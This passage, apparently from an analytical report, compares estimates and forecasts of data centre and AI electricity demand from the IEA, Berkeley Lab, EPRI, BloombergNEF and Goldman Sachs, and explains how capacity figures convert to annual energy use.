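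Kamiya and Coroamă also gave a grade of only "low-medium" to a model that their sponsor, the 4E programme, had produced in 2019. The model started from the IEA's 2017 estimates and projected them forward using expected traffic and efficiency gains. Its figure for 2020, 220 TWh, nevertheless nearly matched the later estimate from company reports. A weak method can be accurate over a few years if it starts from a good estimate.

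Kamiya and Coroamă also made two estimates for 2023. The first added up the best regional figures and gave 290 to 470 TWh, with a central value of 360 TWh. The second used electricity data from 60 large operators, which consumed 320 TWh. They attributed about 200 TWh of this to data centres, filling gaps with proxies such as emissions and water use. They assumed that the 60 companies made up 70% to 90% of the hyperscale and colocation market, so they scaled the 200 TWh up to between 220 and 285 TWh. They then added 71 TWh for enterprise sites and 10 to 20 TWh for all others. This gave 300 to 380 TWh, which they adopted as their overall range.

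The IEA's 361 TWh for 2023 is in the upper part of that range. Its breakdown also fits, though less closely. The 260 TWh for hyperscale and colocation sites is well within the company-based range, but the 100 TWh for enterprise sites is somewhat more than the 81 to 91 TWh that Kamiya and Coroamă attribute to everything else.

### How much of the demand is due to AI

The IEA uses the electricity consumed by accelerated servers, 62 TWh in 2024, as its proxy for AI. Another approach is to start from the supply of chips. Alex de Vries-Gao, then publishing as Alex de Vries, did this in October 2023 using Nvidia's sales. He calculated that the AI servers Nvidia sold in 2023 could use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year, and that those it might sell in 2027 could use another 85 to 134 TWh a year.

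Each figure covers only one year's production, so the figures must be added up to get total consumption. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, the IEA probably missed this in a 2024 report that projected 90 TWh for AI in 2026. They assumed that annual production rises by the same amount each year from 2023 to 2027, and got a total of 14 to 17 TWh in 2023 and 236 to 365 TWh in 2027. The same calculation gives roughly 40 to 57 TWh for 2024, a little below the IEA's 62 TWh. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because de Vries-Gao assumed that every chip runs at full power all year, which makes the result too high, and left out other manufacturers' chips, which makes it too low.

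The IEA's proxy also has errors in both directions. It misses AI servers without accelerators, a group large enough for Shehabi and colleagues to model separately. It also counts only the electricity that the servers themselves use. Applying Berkeley Lab's PUE of about 1.14 for AI facilities raises the total from 62 TWh to 71 TWh, or 17% of world data centre electricity, before counting any storage or network equipment.

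The amount of electricity AI uses is still uncertain. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that it used 30 to 50 TWh worldwide in 2023, but Shehabi and colleagues estimate that accelerated servers used more than 40 TWh that year in the United States alone. If the country had about half of the world's AI computing, as Kamiya and Coroamă assume elsewhere, the world figure would be over 80 TWh, which is more than the IEA's estimate for 2024. Berkeley Lab has since revised its estimates for past years downward, which has probably narrowed this gap, but the update does not give a new AI figure for 2023.

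Kamiya and Coroamă expect AI to use 200 to 400 TWh worldwide in 2030. They checked this range against the cost of chips. Using 100 TWh a year would take at least 11.4 million Nvidia B200 chips, each drawing a kilowatt continuously, and these would cost over $340 billion at $30,000 apiece. They dismissed projections of 700 to 900 TWh because those would require more than $2 trillion of chips. Their own range already looks low, since AI servers in the United States alone use about 357 TWh in 2030 in the Reference Case of Smith and colleagues.

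### How independent the estimates are

Many of the same people contributed to these estimates. The IEA thanks George Kamiya for "valuable input to the analysis and drafting" of *Energy and AI*, which appeared a month after his own review. The report's peer reviewers included Vlad Coroamă, Arman Shehabi, Jonathan Koomey, Eric Masanet and Ericsson's Jens Malmodin. Shehabi, Koomey and Masanet co-wrote Berkeley Lab's 2024 report. Masanet also led the 2020 world study, and Malmodin led the estimate from company reports.

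This is not improper, because few people work on the subject and an agency that wants competent reviewers has to ask them. Reviewers also do not control the result, as the gap between 154 and 176 TWh shows. Shared data and assumptions are a bigger problem than shared personnel. The IEA and Berkeley Lab both start from IDC's shipment data. When the laboratory halved its utilisation rate for inference, it was correcting a value from the report that the IEA had relied on, so comparing the two models could not have exposed the error.

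The review by Kamiya and Coroamă is also only partly independent. Their regional sum uses 70 to 130 TWh for China, the range the IEA had published a month earlier. Even in their sum of company data, the 71 TWh for enterprise sites is the 2018 figure from Masanet's model, and they assume it had not changed by 2023.

The company reports depend least on these models. They support a minimum of roughly 200 TWh for 2023, although part of that is also estimated. The IEA's figure of 260 TWh for hyperscale and colocation use would be right if the 60 companies accounted for about 77% of that market. Kamiya and Coroamă assume a range of 70% to 90%, which includes that value, but they do not derive it from a count of the missing companies.

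## Comparing forecasts from EPRI, BloombergNEF and Goldman Sachs

EPRI (a US research institute that works mainly for electricity companies), BloombergNEF and the investment bank Goldman Sachs have all raised their forecasts of data centre demand sharply since the IEA's report of April 2025. The forecasts are awkward to compare because EPRI mostly uses terawatt-hours, BloombergNEF uses gigawatts, and Goldman Sachs sometimes gives only a percentage.

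### EPRI

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) started from an average estimate of 152 TWh for US data centres in 2023 and applied four growth rates up to 2030:

- 3.7% a year gives 196 TWh. The rate comes from a forecast of the industry's financial growth that the data company Statista made before the release of ChatGPT.
- 5% gives 214 TWh and comes from an expert whom EPRI commissioned.
- 10% gives 296 TWh and matches both a McKinsey estimate and a second expert's view.
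- 15% gives 404 TWh and assumes that AI spreads quickly while efficiency improves little.

EPRI's October 2024 update, its last before the IEA's report, already drew on surveys of data centre capacity. The 2026 edition of *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, uses state-level data on sites that are operating, under construction or planned. It estimates that US data centres used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030.

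The range depends on how many projects developers finish. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario includes most sites under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes all sites under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning, and puts data centres at 13% of US electricity, or roughly 580 TWh. The high scenario includes all sites under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning.

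EPRI describes the new projections as about 60% higher than those of 2024. Both ends of the range have nearly doubled since May 2024, so the 60% increase is probably relative to the October update.

### BloombergNEF

BloombergNEF tracks US data centre projects and estimates how much capacity will open, allowing for the time developers need to secure land, power and permits and then build. In April 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha's *Power for AI* forecast growth from almost 35 GW in 2024 to 78 GW in 2035. It also forecast that average hourly demand would rise from 16 to 49 gigawatt-hours, equivalent to an increase from about 140 to 430 TWh a year.

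BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid* raised the 2035 forecast to 106 GW in December 2025. In July 2026, its *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* raised it again, to 194 GW, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects since December. It also forecast 118 GW for 2030. Data centres would use about 20% of US electricity in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Kou and Limandibhratha had expected 8.6%.

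Only clients can read the full BloombergNEF report. The public summary does not define installed capacity or explain what chance of completion BloombergNEF gives each project.

### Goldman Sachs

Several teams at Goldman Sachs publish forecasts, and their figures are not always consistent. Two months before the IEA's report, Goldman Sachs' *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025) forecast that world demand would grow by as much as 165% between 2023 and 2030. Its analysts modelled cloud computing, traditional business computing and AI separately. They expected total demand to rise from about 55 GW to 84 GW in 2027, with AI's share growing from 14% to 27%.

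Goldman Sachs described the 84 GW as a 50% increase on 2023, which implies 56 GW in 2023. Growth of 165% from that level would give about 148 GW in 2030, but Goldman Sachs expected only 122 GW of data centre capacity by the end of that year. The two figures probably come from separate models, or one includes cooling and the other does not.

Goldman Sachs (2025) raised the growth forecast to 175% in December. Goldman Sachs' *How Rising Hyperscaler Reinvestment Impacts the 6 Ps Driving Power Growth/Constraints* (2026) raised it to 220% in March, but the public summary doesn't describe the model. Goldman Sachs made its latest revision in September 2026. According to 赵's *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, it now expects world demand to grow by 170% from 2025 to 2030 and has raised its forecast for US demand in 2030 from 83 to 108 GW.

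Goldman Sachs' commodities team uses a more transparent method in *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). It starts with construction schedules that the data company Aterio compiles from permits, official announcements and satellite images. The team assumes that about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year will open on time, and about 50% over two years. It then multiplies that capacity by 70% to get demand, which rises from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

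In November, Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that another 52 GW could open in 2028. Added to the 95 GW that the commodities team expects by the end of 2027, this makes 147 GW of capacity, or 103 GW of demand if demand is 70% of capacity. That is only 5 GW below the 108 GW forecast for 2030, so either growth nearly stops after 2028 or the two forecasts are inconsistent.

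| Forecast | Region | Start | End | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, May 2024 | US | 152 TWh (2023) | 196–404 TWh (2030) | Assumed growth rates |
| Blanford and colleagues, 2026 | US | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh (2030) | Share of projects completed |
| Kou and Limandibhratha, April 2025 | US | almost 35 GW (2024) | 78 GW (2035) | Tracked projects |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US | 47 GW (2025) | 118 GW (2030) | Tracked projects |
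| Goldman Sachs, February 2025 | World | 2023 | +165% (2030) | Demand by type of work |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | US | 31 GW (2025) | 66 GW (2027) | Construction schedules |
| 赵, on Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | World | 2025 | +170% (2030) | Model not public |

(The 47 GW comes from Utility Dive, which reported on the July forecast.)

### Converting capacity to energy

Annual electricity use in terawatt-hours equals capacity in gigawatts multiplied by 8.76 and by the load factor. The IEA expects US data centres to have about 100 GW of total installed capacity in 2030, which gives 426 TWh at the IEA's load factor of about 49%. At 80%, the same capacity would use about 700 TWh.

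Berkeley Lab assumed in 2024 that an AI training server draws on average only about 60% of its rated power, even if it works about 80% of the time. Most data centres also have spare capacity, so 80% is probably too high an estimate of their average draw as a share of capacity.

The industry usually quotes nameplate capacity, the load a site's designers planned for. When presenting the results of Shehabi and colleagues in January 2025, Sarah Smith of Berkeley Lab warned that this figure does not necessarily relate to the site's peak load or to "any value that can be used to convert to estimated consumption".

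Smith and colleagues later roughly converted their electricity forecasts into grid capacity. They assumed that data centres use on average 50% of the grid capacity they request, because operators need backup and time for maintenance, though they note that there is little evidence for this figure. On that assumption, the 649 TWh in their Reference Case requires 148 GW of grid connections. Their scenario with busier AI servers reaches 782 TWh but also requires 148 GW, because the same equipment runs harder. Readers therefore can't tell the two forecasts apart from capacity alone, even though they differ by 133 TWh.

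Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with existing sites in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. They studied 403 data centres with a total capacity of about 16 GW. Their central assumption, a load of 58%, gives 82 TWh a year, while loads of 48% to 70% give 68 to 99 TWh. They could not narrow the range because they had no data on each site's workload or spare capacity.

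Other forecasters' ratios vary even more, partly because they measure capacity differently:

| Source | Capacity measured | Average use as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, US in 2030 | Total installed capacity | 49% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2030 | Requested grid connection | 50% |
| Guidi and colleagues, 2024–25 | Electrical capacity of the whole site | 58% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025–27 | Capacity of open data centres | 70% |
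| Kou and Limandibhratha, 2024 and 2035 | Data centre power demand | 46% and 63% |
| Blanford and colleagues, 2024 and 2030 | Nominal IT capacity | 50–58% and 68–77% |

(The last two rows follow from the published energy and capacity figures. EPRI's percentages are higher partly because the electricity includes cooling but the capacity does not.)

Much of the growth in EPRI's forecast comes from the rise in its ratio. Blanford and colleagues expect 56 to 132 GW of nominal IT capacity in 2030. At the 2024 ratio, this capacity would use only about 260 to 620 TWh, instead of 380 to 790 TWh. The higher ratio may be reasonable if today's half-empty sites fill up, but the list of projects alone does not show it.

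Annual electricity use also depends on when capacity opens. Goldman Sachs multiplies capacity at the end of 2027 by 70% to get 66 GW, which would be about 580 TWh if it lasted all year. But more than a third of that capacity opens during 2027. Using the average of the capacity at the start and end of the year gives about 470 TWh.

### Comparing two forecasts step by step

Suppose a reader wants to compare BloombergNEF's 118 GW with the IEA's 426 TWh.

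Both figures are for the United States in 2030, so they need no adjustment for region or year. Percentage growth forecasts must also share a starting year to be comparable. Goldman Sachs's latest forecast, from September, is for 170% growth from 2025, while its March forecast was for 220% growth from 2023, so the lower percentage doesn't mean a lower forecast. The September forecast replaced one of 117% growth from 2025. If that was the March forecast recalculated from 2025, the September forecast implies growth of almost 300% from 2023.

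BloombergNEF's figures probably leave out cooling. Kou and Limandibhratha's average of 16 GW for 2024 comes to 140 TWh, well below the IEA's 183 TWh. Multiplying the 140 TWh by the IEA's PUE for the United States, 1.32, gives 185 TWh, which is close to the IEA's figure. BloombergNEF also labels its project pipeline "IT load".

Similar estimates for a past year can hide differences in what they cover, though. EPRI's estimate of 177 to 192 TWh for 2024 is close to the IEA's but, unlike the IEA's, includes cryptocurrency mining. If mining used about 70 TWh, as the US Energy Information Administration estimated for 2023, EPRI's figure for all other data centres would be only 107 to 122 TWh. EPRI may assume much less mining than that, but the two estimates must still differ in which sites they count, how much electricity they attribute to those sites, or both.

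If BloombergNEF's 118 GW of capacity already includes cooling, it corresponds to about 505 TWh at the IEA's load factor. If it covers only IT equipment, adding cooling at the IEA's 2030 PUE of 1.23 raises the capacity to 145 GW and the electricity use to about 620 TWh. BloombergNEF's forecast is therefore roughly 80 to 200 TWh higher than the IEA's. The gap would be larger at the higher load factors that BloombergNEF expected in 2025.

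Forecasts are best compared with others published at about the same time. The IEA made its projection in April 2025 and has barely changed it since. Kou and Limandibhratha published BloombergNEF's figures for 2024 and 2035 the same month. Steady growth between those figures would give about 260 TWh in 2030, or 320 TWh with cooling. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 was at least 100 TWh below the IEA's in April 2025 and is now at least 80 TWh above it. Most of the current gap is due to projects that developers have announced since then.

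BloombergNEF forecasts that data centre capacity will grow by about 20% a year from the end of 2025, while the IEA's figures imply that electricity use will grow by 14% a year from 2025. This difference in growth is the real disagreement left after the other steps, and the next step is to check whether developers can build as fast as BloombergNEF forecasts.

Even if two totals match, the forecasters may have reached them in different ways. The IEA used an equipment model to forecast that US data centres will use 426 TWh in 2030, up from 183 TWh in 2024. In 2024, Mackay, Miller and colleagues at Goldman Sachs forecast US growth of 15% a year. Applying that rate to the IEA's 2024 figure gives about 423 TWh in 2030, within 1% of the IEA's forecast, without using any data about servers.

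Kou and Limandibhratha cite a BloombergNEF forecast that data centres worldwide will use 1,200 TWh in 2035, close to the IEA's 1,193 TWh. BloombergNEF starts from how much data people will use and how much energy it takes to process, store and move it. The similarity between the two figures is weak evidence that either is right, since their errors may happen to cancel out.

### What each method does well, and how it fails

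Forecasts based on shipments count equipment that companies have bought. Buyers rarely leave expensive AI chips uninstalled, and chip factories' output limits how many they can install. Shipment data also avoids the double counting that can occur when a developer announces the same data centre in more than one state.

Forecasts of future shipments can lag behind the market. Smith and colleagues report that chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, after which analysts have much less information. IDC's newer forecast of US server shipments in 2028 is 20% higher than the one Berkeley Lab used in its 2024 report. The IEA still relies mainly on the 2024 series, which is a good reason to suspect its US projection is too low.

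Shipments also do not show whether a site will have power. BloombergNEF's July report includes a second scenario, based on expected sales of AI chips, that exceeds the project-based forecast by 42 GW in 2030, according to Utility Dive. BloombergNEF puts the gap at 63 GW in 2033 and attributes it to energy constraints. It suggests that companies may buy fewer chips, send more of them abroad or replace old ones sooner.

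Lists of projects are better for predicting where demand will appear. A data centre has an address, needs permits and takes years to build, so many of the sites that will open by 2030 can already be identified. Blanford and colleagues can therefore estimate that data centres will use 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity in 2030, which they couldn't do from server shipments alone.

But many projects are speculative, and some are counted more than once. EPRI noted in 2024 that electricity companies often receive several requests for the same project, from its owner and from developers hoping to work for the owner. Goldman Sachs's commodities team found that developers often apply in several regions and then choose the best site. In the past, only about 72% of the data centres scheduled to open within a year did so on time. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totalling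 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data centre. In October 2026 EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* again warned that requested grid capacity alone is not a reliable guide to future load.

Forecasts based on project lists can also be too low, because the lists leave out projects that nobody has announced yet. The United States had over 47 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast. This problem is worse for later years, which helps explain why BloombergNEF's 2035 forecast has risen much faster than its 2030 one.

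Forecasting with an assumed growth rate needs the least data, and anyone can check the calculation. It also makes disagreements easy to see, such as when one forecaster chooses 10% and another chooses 15%.

Growth rates, however, do not show when a trend will change. US data centre consumption was nearly flat from 2010 to 2017 and then began to climb again. EPRI's two lowest scenarios from May 2024 put it at 196 and 214 TWh in 2030, but the IEA and Berkeley Lab both estimate that US data centres already used more than either amount in 2025.

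For the next year or two, construction schedules and chip orders are the best guides, and a forecaster who has both should check one against the other. For 2030, project lists and shipment forecasts each omit something important, so the gap between them indicates the uncertainty better than either one's own range. After 2030, every method depends heavily on assumed growth.

The best forecast to use also depends on the decision. A grid planner needs to know local peak load and may prefer a high estimate, because power lines take years to build. An investor may care more about which projects will open next year, and a government setting climate policy needs to know annual energy use.

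There is little evidence that forecasts differ because of who paid for them. In early 2025 Goldman Sachs, whose clients invest in data centres, forecast that data centre electricity demand worldwide would grow by up to 165% from 2023 to 2030. The IEA's figures, published two months later, imply growth of 162%.
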